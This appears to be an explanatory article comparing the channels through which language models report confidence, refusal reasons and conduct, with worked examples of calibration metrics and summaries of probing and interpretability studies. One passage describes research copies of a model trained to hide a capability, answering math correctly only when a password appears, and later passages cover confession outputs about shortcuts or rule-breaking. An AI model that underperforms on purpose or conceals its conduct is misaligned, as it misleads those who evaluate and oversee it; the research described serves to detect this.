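# How a language model reports on itself: separate output channels compared with natural language

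## What are the ways a model can report on itself?

A large language model is a computer program that writes answers, essays and code by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. People who rely on such a model often need information about the model as well as its answer. A doctor checking a drug dose wants to know how likely the answer is to be right, a user whose request was rejected wants to know why, and a programmer wants to know whether the model ran the tests that the instructions called for. The simplest way to find out is to ask the model. Its reply comes at the end of a long calculation, and researchers can also take a report from earlier points in that calculation or train the model to write its report in a separate output. Each of these routes is a channel, and different channels can give different reports about the same answer.

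Confidence, meaning how likely an answer is to be right, is the easiest kind of report to check, because someone can mark the answers and compare the results with the stated confidence. Refusal reasons are harder to check because they are claims about what caused the refusal. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal by Claude itself arrives as ordinary text. When a separate classifier stops the response midway, the developer receives a structured field with a policy category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation. That field describes the classifier's decision, not the model's own processing. Reports on conduct cover whether the model followed its instructions, took a shortcut or broke a rule. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a channel that OpenAI built for these reports, in which the model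 produces a second output, the confession, that training rewards only for honesty about the first.

### From text to the next token

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. For each token position, it keeps a vector of thousands of numbers called the hidden state. The model is a stack of layers, each of which adds two updates to the hidden state (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and then a small network processes the result at each position separately.

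After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state at the final position with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison yields a score called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative numbers of any size, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. If there were only three candidate tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

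The steps so far make up one forward pass, and chance enters only afterwards, when the software picks a token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares the pick to a dart thrown at a line one unit long, which the model has divided into pieces, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.45 can have the largest piece, yet more than half of the throws will land elsewhere. Common settings change the pieces before the throw, for instance by removing the tiny ones, while "greedy" decoding always picks the most probable token. The software then adds the chosen token to the text, and the next forward pass begins.

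The draw discards the probabilities, so a reader who sees the numeral "9" cannot tell whether its probability was 0.99 or 0.40. That probability reflects how typical the continuation is of the text the model learned from, rather than the chance that the answer is right, a difference Aboulalaâ stresses. The difference matters most when a chain of reasoning has gone wrong. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, points out that the tokens of the wrong answer can then be very likely, because they follow naturally from the faulty steps before them.

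### Where each channel takes its report

A verbalized report comes from the end of the process. The model writes "90%" or hedges with "it is likely that", and the reader needs only the text. The model produces the "90" like any other token, by computing logits, applying a softmax and sampling.

Software can record the probabilities before the model samples each token and average them over the tokens of the answer. It can also ask the model whether its answer is correct, then compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. This score is usually called P(True). *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) computes it from the logits, pooling the variant spellings of each word, so the model never has to write either one.

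A model can also report on itself with a reserved token, which has none of the associations that the model has learned for words like "True" and "False". *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (2024) trained a model to append one new token to its correct answers and a different one to its incorrect answers. *I Don't Know* (2024) added a single token for missing knowledge and trained the model to shift probability to that token where it would otherwise have predicted something false. In both cases, the token's probability can serve as the report. So can its appearance in the text, as with the uncertainty marker that *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to produce while reasoning.

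A probe reads the model's hidden state before any logits are computed. The probe in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights on answers already marked right or wrong, without changing the model. A separate head does similar arithmetic but is an added part of the model, beside the output layer. A survey table in *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) lists one early example as P(I Know). It scores a hidden state from the final layer and needs training, whereas P(True) needs only the output scores.

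The remaining channels produce text, but under different conditions from the main answer. A confession is a second output with its own reward. An adapter is a small set of added weights, and *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained one to make models describe what they had learned. The experiment started with many copies of one model, each trained to have a known behavior, such as answering math questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. A single adapter was then trained to make every copy describe its own behavior. The test, as formulated in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), is to attach the same adapter to a copy that was not used to train the adapter and check whether the description is correct.

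| Channel | Source of the report | Sampled or computed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | The finished text | Sampled | Text |
| Token probabilities | Softmax output, before the draw | Computed | Token probabilities |
| Reserved tokens | Probability of a token set aside, or its appearance | Either | Token probabilities or text |
| Probe | Hidden state at a chosen layer | Computed | Hidden states |
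| Separate head | Hidden state, through an added output layer | Computed | Hidden states, or the score if the developer releases it |
| Second output | A further text after the answer | Sampled | Text |
| Adapter | Text from the model with added weights | Sampled | Model weights to attach it, text to read it |

Studies often compare these channels with sample agreement. The software draws perhaps ten answers to one question and counts how many match, to estimate how likely the model is to give each answer. This method requires only text, but ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a verbal statement, a token probability and a probe each take roughly as much computation as a single run.

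### An emission rule and a training path

The table sorts channels by where the report comes from, but not by how the model was trained to produce it. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) define a confidence channel by both. The emission rule turns what the model has generated so far into a report, and the training path is the route by which the training objective affects the value of that report. They wrote the definition for confidence scores, but it also applies to reports about refusals and conduct if a report can be a sentence instead of a number. Under this definition, an ordinary answer and a confession share an emission rule, since both are plain text from the same weights, but they count as different channels because their training differs.

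The main division among emission rules is between sampled and computed reports. If a model writes its confidence as a sampled numeral, a second run on the same text may give a different numeral. Fan and colleagues show that the expected squared error of a sampled report equals the squared error of its average plus its variance. If a model writes 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half, its average is 0.8 and its variance adds 0.01 to the expected squared error, whatever the truth is. A computed report has no variance term because the same text always gives the same number.

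A model can avoid the penalty by settling on one numeral for each context. This doesn't require different contexts to share a numeral, but in practice they do. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) asked for a probability from 0 to 100, with instructions to use the full range and avoid round numbers. The written replies still took only 3 to 19 distinct values, while P(True) took 440 to 1,330.

The training path matters most under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the standard way to train models that reason at length before answering. The model attempts a question several times, and an automatic check marks each attempt by comparing a mathematical result with the known answer or running a program against tests. In GRPO, a widely used version of RLVR, the software subtracts the group's average mark from each attempt's mark and divides by the spread. If two of eight attempts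 succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failures less likely. Because the check covers only the answer, a wrong answer followed by "95% sure" gets the same zero as one followed by "this is a guess", and nothing in the reward lowers the model's confidence in its mistakes. Fan and colleagues describe the resulting models as systematically overconfident. Developers can add a reward term for confidence, but when the model writes its confidence as a numeral, the term can only reward the numeral that happened to be sampled. Training can correct a computed score directly, because the software can calculate how a small change in each weight would change the score.

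### Scoring ten answers

"Accurate", "calibrated" and "faithful" describe separate properties of a report, though people use all three loosely for any report they trust. An accurate report is true, as when a model writes that it skipped a test and the log shows that it did. For a set of answers, accuracy is the share that are right. A confidence of 70% cannot be true or false of a single answer, so it is judged by calibration, meaning that about 70% of all the answers with that score should be right. A faithful report reflects the internal state or cause it claims to describe, which cannot be checked just by marking answers right or wrong.

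The usual score for calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). With answers grouped into bins by reported confidence, ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. AUROC measures ranking. Among all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it is the share in which the right answer has the higher confidence score, with ties counting half. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher is better for AUROC.

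Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Channel A reports a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, and channel B reports 0.6 for every answer. Channel C reports 0.8 for six answers, five of which are right, and 0.3 for the other four, one of which is right.

| Channel | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| B: always 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 |
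| C: 0.8 or 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Channel B has a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which answers to check. Someone could turn A into B by subtracting 0.3 from every report, without learning anything about any answer. Channel C has a slightly worse ECE, because its scores of 0.8 and 0.3 differ slightly from the actual accuracies of 83% (five out of six) and 25% (one out of four). But a person who rechecks only the four answers with a score of 0.3 will catch three of the four mistakes. Of the 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, C ranks 15 correctly, ties on 8 and gets 1 backwards. Counting each tie as half, that is 19 out of 24, or 0.79.

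The last column shows why C has the best Brier score. The score is the calibration error in squared form, minus the resolution, plus a constant for how unpredictable the outcomes are. With six of ten answers right, the constant is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared distances between each group's success rate and the overall rate. C's groups have success rates of 83% and 25%, compared with 60% overall, so its resolution is about 0.08. A and B each put all ten answers in one group, so their resolution is zero.

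Real channels show the same pattern. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared verbal confidence, a probe and sample agreement on the same 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models. With ten bins, verbal confidence had an ECE of 0.033, about the same as the probe's and half that of sample agreement (0.068). Its resolution was also half that of sample agreement (0.032 against 0.064), and its Brier score was the worst of the three. The models answered only 28% of the questions correctly, and the verbal scores stayed close to that rate, much as channel B's do. The verbal scores had also been recalibrated, which by itself lowers ECE, so their low ECE is weak evidence that the models' own words were well calibrated.

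A model's report can also rank predictions well but be poorly calibrated. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a forecasting model on 3,020 predictions and found that a probe and the model's written probability ranked them about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the written probability had about twice the ECE, 0.093 against 0.044, and predictions at 0.93 came true only 70% of the time. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, because anyone with enough labeled examples can remap the scores so that 0.93 becomes 0.70. A remapping that keeps the order doesn't change the AUROC, but it also can't separate answers that share one score.

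Changing how a model's confidence score is read from its output can make the score better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, without retraining. Fan and colleagues took models trained on mathematics with GRPO and replaced the sampled numeral with an average of all the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.864. Expected calibration error (ECE) barely changed, from 0.199 to 0.192, because the digit probabilities came from training that had not optimized for calibration.

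### Calibrated and still unfaithful

None of these scores measures what happens inside the model. In a hypothetical case, channel B is what the model writes about the ten answers, and channel C comes from a probe on the same ten. The written 0.6 matches the success rate exactly, but the report is unfaithful because it leaves out information in the hidden states about which answers are likely to be wrong. A report can also be faithful but miscalibrated, as when a model has high internal confidence in a wrong answer and its wording conveys that confidence.

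In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) score how closely a model's expressed confidence matches its internal confidence. They rate how decisive each step of the model's reasoning sounds, estimate the internal confidence behind it, and subtract the difference between the two from 1. The score does not depend on whether the answer is correct. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) use a looser standard, under which each model can use "perhaps" or "I think" for any level of confidence as long as it does so consistently. Across 13 models, the confidence behind a given hedge changed from one task to another, and different hedges tended to reflect similar levels of internal confidence.

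The gap between a model's hidden state and its output is clearest when both come from the same forward pass. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models yes-or-no questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe at the last token of the prompt recovered the answer supported by the premises at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own "Yes" and "No" probabilities at that position favored that answer on only 35% to 52.5% of the items. The set had only 80 items, but a control probe trained on shuffled labels did much worse, so the probe's accuracy was not due to an ability to fit any set of labels. It is less clear what the gap means for the models' behavior, because pushing the hidden state along the direction the probe had found did not reliably change the answer.

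Confidence is also difficult to assess because nobody can observe a model's internal confidence directly. Gani and colleagues estimated it in three ways: from hidden states, from token probabilities and from repeated sampling. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the averages were 0.81, 0.69 and 0.76 on the same material, so a faithfulness score depends partly on which estimator is used.

A successful probe also does not prove that the model holds information about itself. *Knowing Without Naming* predicted one model's failures from the average failures of five other models on the same questions, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A probe on the model's own hidden states reached only 0.58 to 0.72. Such a probe may largely be detecting that some questions are hard for every model. Similarly, Ghosh and colleagues found that on factual questions, a classifier given only the words of the question often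 matched an early-layer probe at predicting whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. A report is faithful only if it changes when the model's internal state changes and the question stays the same.

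## How can confidence be read from a model without taking its word for it?

Software can calculate a confidence score from the numbers a model produces while answering, without the model writing anything about itself. The score is usually the probability of something other than the answer being right, such as the answer's exact wording or the word "True" after it, although it is a number between 0 and 1 and can look like the chance of a right answer. It is useful to the extent that it correlates with the answer being right.

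### The probability of the wording

The simplest readout uses the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. Their product is the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Researchers therefore often take the geometric mean, which for an answer of n tokens is the nth root of the product:

answer likelihood = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71.

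This number measures how likely the model was to use those words after that prompt. A model may be sure of a fact and still divide its probability among several ways of writing it. It can name the first US president as "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president", and each wording takes probability from the other. The example comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study of models with 800 million to 52 billion weights.

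The researchers removed the problem by listing the possible answers and giving each a letter, so that every answer was a single token. In this format, the largest models' probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, and calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. Calibration got worse when the last option was replaced with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. Comparing a few concrete options is apparently easier for a model than judging whether any of them is right.

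### P(True)

Most questions don't come with a list of options, so Kadavath and colleagues turned the model's own answer into one. The prompt repeats the question, gives the model's answer as a "proposed answer", and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability of "A", usually as a share of the two:

P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

The wording of the answer matters less here, because the model is given the answer and scores whether it is true. But the model is also judging text that it found plausible enough to write. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when judging smaller models' answers than when judging their own.

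P(True) also depended on the prompt. Without worked examples, most scores were close to 50% and calibration was poor. Adding twenty examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of right and wrong answers. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before it judged one of them helped more with short answers than with programs and long mathematical solutions. With these additions to the prompt, answers that the largest model scored above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than its answers in general.

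Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) later used the name P(True) for a different measurement in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They asked models to write down the probability that a fixed answer was correct. That number is a verbalized report, subject to all the effects of sampling, and results for it are weak evidence about the token probability that Kadavath and colleagues measured.

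### Averaging over the digits the model did not write

A written confidence also leaves probabilities behind. Suppose a model writes "95". At the tens position, the digit 9 had a probability of 0.7 and the digit 6 had 0.3, and the units digit was almost certain to be 5. A reader who sees "95" cannot tell that the model would have written "65" in three runs out of ten. The digit expectation includes both possibilities by averaging each position over the digits 0 to 9:

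confidence = 10 × (average tens digit) + (average units digit)

The average tens digit is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.1, so the confidence is 81 + 5 = 86.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, applied this formula to four tasks in which a model sorts texts into categories. Its largest effect was to increase the number of different scores. On 872 movie reviews, Qwen3-32B wrote eight different confidence values and gave more than half of the reviews a 95, while the digit expectation produced 630 different values.

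The extra values help an operator who wants to accept confident answers and send the rest to a person. With the written numbers, sending the least confident 23.6% of the reviews to a person left 97.9% accuracy on the remainder. To reach 98%, the operator had to use the next available threshold, which sent 39.7% to a person. With the digit expectation, sending 28.1% was enough to reach 98%.

The gains in ranking were smaller. Averaged over the four tasks, AUROC rose from 0.661 for the written number to 0.670 for the digit expectation, compared with 0.623 for the probability of the category label. Merdjanovska and colleagues put more weight on the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is the average accuracy on the remaining answers as the operator rejects more of the least confident ones. The digit expectation raised this from 0.713 to 0.736, while random scores gave 0.652. Averaging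 four sampled written confidences did about as well (0.734) but took four times as much computation. Asking the model for its two best guesses, with a confidence for each, gave a better AUROC (0.689) and a better ECE (0.202 against 0.234) than the digit expectation.

The same kind of averaging raised AUROC by much more on mathematics, as the previous section described. Fan and colleagues found a similar gain before any reinforcement learning, from 0.644 to 0.765. ECE hardly improved in either the classification study or the mathematics results. If a model puts nearly all its probability on 9 as the first digit of its confidence, the averaged confidence stays in the nineties however often the model is wrong.

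The formula is also an approximation, because the units digit can depend on the tens digit. If the model would have followed a 6 with a 0, the two possible reports were 95 and 60, and their probability-weighted average is 84.5 instead of 86. Software would have to run the model again for each possible tens digit to find this out. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept the error because the tens digit accounts for most of the value.

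### From "do I know this?" to a trained estimator

The 2022 study also introduced P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", a score that does not depend on any particular answer. It is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, as predicted by a separate head that reads the hidden state at the question's last token. To make the training labels, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and marked them. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then trained the head and the rest of the model together.

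Such labels measure how often a model answers correctly, which can differ from whether it knows the answer. A footnote credits the researcher Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A model that picks numbers in that range at random would be right about three times in four, so its label would be near 0.75.

On new trivia questions, the head of the largest model had an AUROC of 0.864 and was very well calibrated. When the researchers trained it only on trivia and tested it on other tasks, its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on predicting the last word of a story passage. Its scores on these tasks were badly calibrated, and mostly too low. Training it on all four tasks raised the AUROC on story passages to 0.853. On grade-school math problems, which neither version was trained on, AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752,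 but the scores went from too low to too high.

In *When Words Fall Short*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both methods as baselines for a newer trained estimator, testing all three on answers from Qwen3-8B models trained with reinforcement learning. The estimator is a full copy of a language model with a linear output on top. Its input is the question and the complete response, and training minimizes its Brier score.

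| Readout | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, math | ECE, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.661 | 0.360 | 0.709 | 0.239 |
| P(True) | 0.543 | 0.260 | 0.490 | 0.380 |
| Trained estimator | 0.757 | 0.087 | 0.862 | 0.037 |

HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article, and the model answered 62.2% of them correctly. Giving every answer a score of 1.0 would have produced an ECE of 0.378, so the token probabilities were almost as badly calibrated as constant certainty. P(True) was no better than guessing on mathematics. This does not directly contradict the 2022 results, which came from models without reinforcement learning and depended on worked examples in the prompt.

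The estimator had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of questions as the test. When Xu and colleagues tested the mathematics version on five other datasets, its AUROC fell to 0.684, not far above the 0.645 of P(True), which needs no training. When the version trained on HotpotQA was trained for too long, its Brier score on unfamiliar datasets worsened from 0.184 to 0.258 while its error on the training questions kept falling. Xu and colleagues suggest that this overfitting explains why several earlier studies found written confidence better than trained estimators.

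An estimator of this kind is also a doubtful case of self-report, because its hidden states come from the separately trained copy and it could in principle score a response from any model. The small head that Fan and colleagues added to a model trained with GRPO is closer to a readout. In a single training run on mathematics, the head reached an AUROC of 0.902 and an ECE of 0.106. The digit expectation, from a GRPO run with the same random seed, reached 0.886 and 0.170. The head did better mainly on calibration, as one would expect of a score fitted to whether answers were right or wrong.

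### How a probe is built

As a formula, the linear probe described in the previous section is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state at one token and one layer, w holds the learned weights, and b is the constant. The sigmoid function is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so a total of 0 becomes 0.5 and a total of 2 becomes 0.88. After fitting w and b on marked answers, researchers test the probe on questions that played no part in the fitting.

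The choice of token determines what information the probe can use. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, the probes read the last token of a prompt that asks how confident the model is, because attention can bring information from all the earlier text to that position. One set of probes reads it before the model answers and another reads it afterwards. Averaged over five open models, AUROC rose from 0.696 before the answer to 0.756 after it on factual questions, and from 0.628 to 0.722 on logic. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, instead read the exact tokens that state the answer, and their classifier detected errors better than existing methods.

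The best layer to probe has to be found by trial. The confidence distillation study fitted a separate probe at every eighth layer and kept the one with the lowest ECE on a held-out part of the training data. The best results usually came from layers 16 to 24, and calibration often got worse in the last layers, where the model prepares its next token. More complicated probes did no better than linear ones. The best probes had an AUROC 0.07 to 0.15 higher and an ECE 0.06 to 0.18 lower than the confidence that the same models wrote after answering, depending on the subject.

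Waiting for the answer takes more than twice as much computation, so the study also trained a predictor on the earlier hidden states to estimate the later probe's score. On factual questions, this predictor reached an AUROC of 0.731, roughly midway between those of the two probes. It had a lower ECE than a probe trained directly on the earlier states, even when each had only 25 training examples.

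A probe reads a model's hidden state, which is part of the calculation that produces the text, so it can reveal something about the model without relying on the model's statements. The probe's weights are learned from answers marked right or wrong, so they do not depend on how people usually talk about being sure. If the probe ranks new answers well, the hidden state contains information related to whether an answer is correct, whether or not the model's words convey it.

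That information may largely be the difficulty of the question, as the previous section noted. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict one model's success from its own hidden states and from those of other models reading the same question. On standard tests, the model's own hidden states predicted its success no better than the other models' did. Ashuach and colleagues suspect this is because different models tend to get the same questions right. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found a small difference between two models of similar ability but different training data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other model's.

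Hidden states may also reflect whether the model is recalling learned associations more than whether its answer is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) separated false answers that draw on what a model has learned about the subject from those that do not. Hidden states for the first kind largely overlapped with those for true answers, and standard detection methods failed to catch these errors. The second kind formed its own clusters and was easy to detect. A probe would then be weakest on mistakes based on familiar associations, which are also hard for a reader to notice.

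Like the P(IK) head, probes do worse on new subjects. Orgad and colleagues found that their classifier generalized only between tasks that need similar skills, and the predictors in the distillation study did much worse when moved to a new domain, such as from factual questions to mathematics. Anyone who uses a probe therefore needs graded answers to the kind of question they will use it on.

### Asking again and counting

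Sample agreement, the text-only method from the previous section, has a simple formula when the software draws K additional answers:

agreement = (number of new answers that match the original) / K

Agreement among repeated samples measures behavior, since it records what the model does when asked again. Researchers therefore use it as a standard for judging other reports. Unlike the labels for P(IK), which also come from repeated samples, agreement doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer 30 times has a P(IK) label of 0 and an agreement of 1.

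Models repeat the same mistake across several answers often enough to matter. Meyer and colleagues put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and drew three extra answers to each. DeepSeek made nine mistakes, and in four of them all three extra answers repeated the mistake. The same happened with two of Sonnet's eight mistakes. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, well below the 0.956 and 0.937 for the confidence that the models wrote with their answers. With so few mistakes the exact figures are unreliable, but the unanimous errors show that agreement measures how consistently a model gives an answer, and a model can repeat a misconception consistently.

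A small number of samples also gives few distinct scores. With three extra answers, agreement can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that this affected how well the method appeared to work. They drew four answers per question and used the accuracy-rejection curve to compare agreement with four other methods. Agreement came first, with 0.808, when the points of the curve were joined by straight lines, as many researchers do. But a straight line assumes that an operator could set a threshold between two answers with the same score. When the curve moved in steps, as the available thresholds do, agreement fell to 0.683 and came last.

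### The same answer under three prompts

When measuring token probabilities, the choice of text to put before the answer matters even more. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested its effect with five open models of 7 to 9 billion weights on four sets of questions (20 combinations). Each model first wrote a short guess and a probability that the guess was correct. They kept the guess, the written probability and the mark fixed, and calculated the geometric mean of the guess's token probabilities after each of three different texts.

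The first text was the bare question followed by "Answer:", all in the user's message. The second put "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply instead. The third used the original prompt, which asked for a best guess and a probability, and started the reply with "Guess:".

| Text before the answer | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question, "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Bare question, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.549 | 0.297 |
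| Original prompt, "Guess:" in the reply | 0.757 | 0.308 |

The average score for the same answers rose from 0.149 after the first text to 0.732 after the third. The ECE was almost identical, although the average score was below the actual accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. AUROC was higher after the original prompt in every combination, so the ranking had also changed, which rescaling the scores could not have done.

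The written probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.702 throughout. A researcher would conclude that they were a better guide than the model's token probabilities when using the bare question, but a worse one when using the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the measure with the higher AUROC changed by more than chance would explain. A similar shift appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion weights.

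Most of the effect came from the instruction, and little from the position of the answer. When Kim and Kang added an instruction to give only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, the AUROC of the token probabilities rose to about 0.72. This is probably because a model without that instruction may open with a full sentence, so a bare name is improbable whether it is right or wrong. Results with multiple-choice questions fit this explanation. The prompts asked for a letter and the model answered with one. The average shift in AUROC was only 0.043, and it never changed which method was better.

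Other choices had smaller or less consistent effects. Using only the first token's probability instead of the geometric mean changed the difference in ECE between written and token confidence by about 0.05. Marking answers by exact match instead of a more lenient rule changed that difference by 0.18 with the bare question and by almost nothing with the original prompt. Marking also affects probes and trained heads, because they are trained on the marks. In the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, automatic matching counted "Hazell" as wrong because the reference answer was "James Hazell". A manual check, which also dropped one disputed question, raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to 91%.

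Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt gives a neutral reading. If a system will use the score to decide whether to show its own answer, they recommend reading the score and setting any threshold under the prompt that produced the answer. That threshold does not suit answers that were not produced under that prompt. When both answers were scored under the original prompt, the one the model had written under that prompt scored 0.187 higher on average than its answer to the same question under a different instruction. When both were scored after the bare question, they differed by only 0.008.

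## When a model states a confidence in words, where does the number come from?

A model samples a written "90%" like any other text, but that doesn't explain what information made "90" likely. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested two hypotheses. Under the "just-in-time" hypothesis, the model judges its confidence from the question and the answer only when prompted to state it. Under the "cached retrieval" hypothesis, the model forms the judgment while it processes the answer, stores it in the hidden states near the answer, and retrieves it when prompted.

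### What the model computes before the request

Attention in these models only runs backwards, so the hidden state at a token cannot depend on later tokens. The prompt in the main experiments gave a question and the model's answer, then a newline, then the request for a confidence rating, and finally "Confidence:". The hidden state at the newline is therefore the same whether or not a request follows. If that state contains a judgment that later affects the rating, the model formed that judgment without being asked.

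The main model was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, which answered 77.4% of the trivia questions correctly. It rated its confidence using ten options from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12. They partly distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.71), but slightly less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (0.75).

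Kumaran and colleagues pasted answers from an earlier run into the prompt. This does not affect the logic, because a hidden state depends on the preceding text, not on who wrote it. However, they began the prompt by telling the model that it would see one of its earlier answers, which might itself encourage an evaluation. They did not test paraphrases of their prompts.

### Five ways of interfering with the report

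The first experiment, steering, looked for a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to confidence. The researchers averaged the states from 25 trials with the highest ratings and subtracted the average from 25 trials with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then added the result to the hidden state at one token and one layer while the model rated other answers:

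new state = old state + strength × direction

Adding the direction raised the stated confidence, and subtracting the direction lowered it. The effect was largest in layers 21 to 25 at the newline and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon, where the model produces its rating. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline, which served as a control, or at the last token before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word.

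Steering shows that a change at the newline can alter the report, but not that the newline normally holds enough information to produce one. To test this, the researchers used activation patching. They took 200 high-confidence trials and replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, so that the model could no longer read its answer. Its confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at a single token and layer, and measured how much of the lost confidence came back:

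recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the drop in confidence. If confidence had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, this would bring it back to about 0.27. Restoring the control token recovered nothing. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly everything, as expected, because the model computes its rating directly from that state.

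Noising, the reverse test, leaves the answer intact and replaces one hidden state with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. Replacing the state at the newline partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25, as did replacing the state at the final colon after layer 30. Replacing the state at the control token again made no difference. The model therefore uses the newline state to produce its normal report, but the report doesn't depend on it entirely.

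To test whether the newline holds information about confidence or only the content of the answer, which the model would judge later, the researchers swapped newline states between trials with questions and answers of similar length. A state from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating in a high-confidence trial, and the opposite swap raised the rating in a low-confidence trial. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between trials with similar confidence, and they peaked at layer 26. Because the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, the newline state must carry something about confidence that transfers from one question to another.

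The last intervention blocked attention between chosen tokens to trace the route information took to the confidence rating. The prompt was shorter and used a scale from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to control token | About 10% | None |
| Final colon to question and answer | About 10% | None |
| Final colon to newline | About 21% | 30–36 |
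| Newline to answer | About 20% | 22–28 |

This is consistent with information moving from the answer to the newline and then, several layers later, from the newline to the final colon. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model does not compute confidence from scratch at the final colon.

The result was less clear with the longer prompt, which had more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the final colon. Blocking the direct connection between the two had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the tokens in between. Blocking every later token from reading the answer changed 70% of the ratings. When only the newline could still read the answer, 40% changed. The newline is therefore an important route but not the only one, and some tokens of the request may read the answer directly. Some computation could also happen after the request, spread over many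 tokens. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant but not the sole pathway in their experiments.

### More than the probability of the wording

A stored judgment could still be a copy of the answer's token probabilities. To check, the researchers predicted the stated confidence from six summaries of those probabilities, including the mean, the minimum and the value for the first token. Together, these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence across trials. The hidden state at the newline explained a further 38% at layer 40, the best layer.

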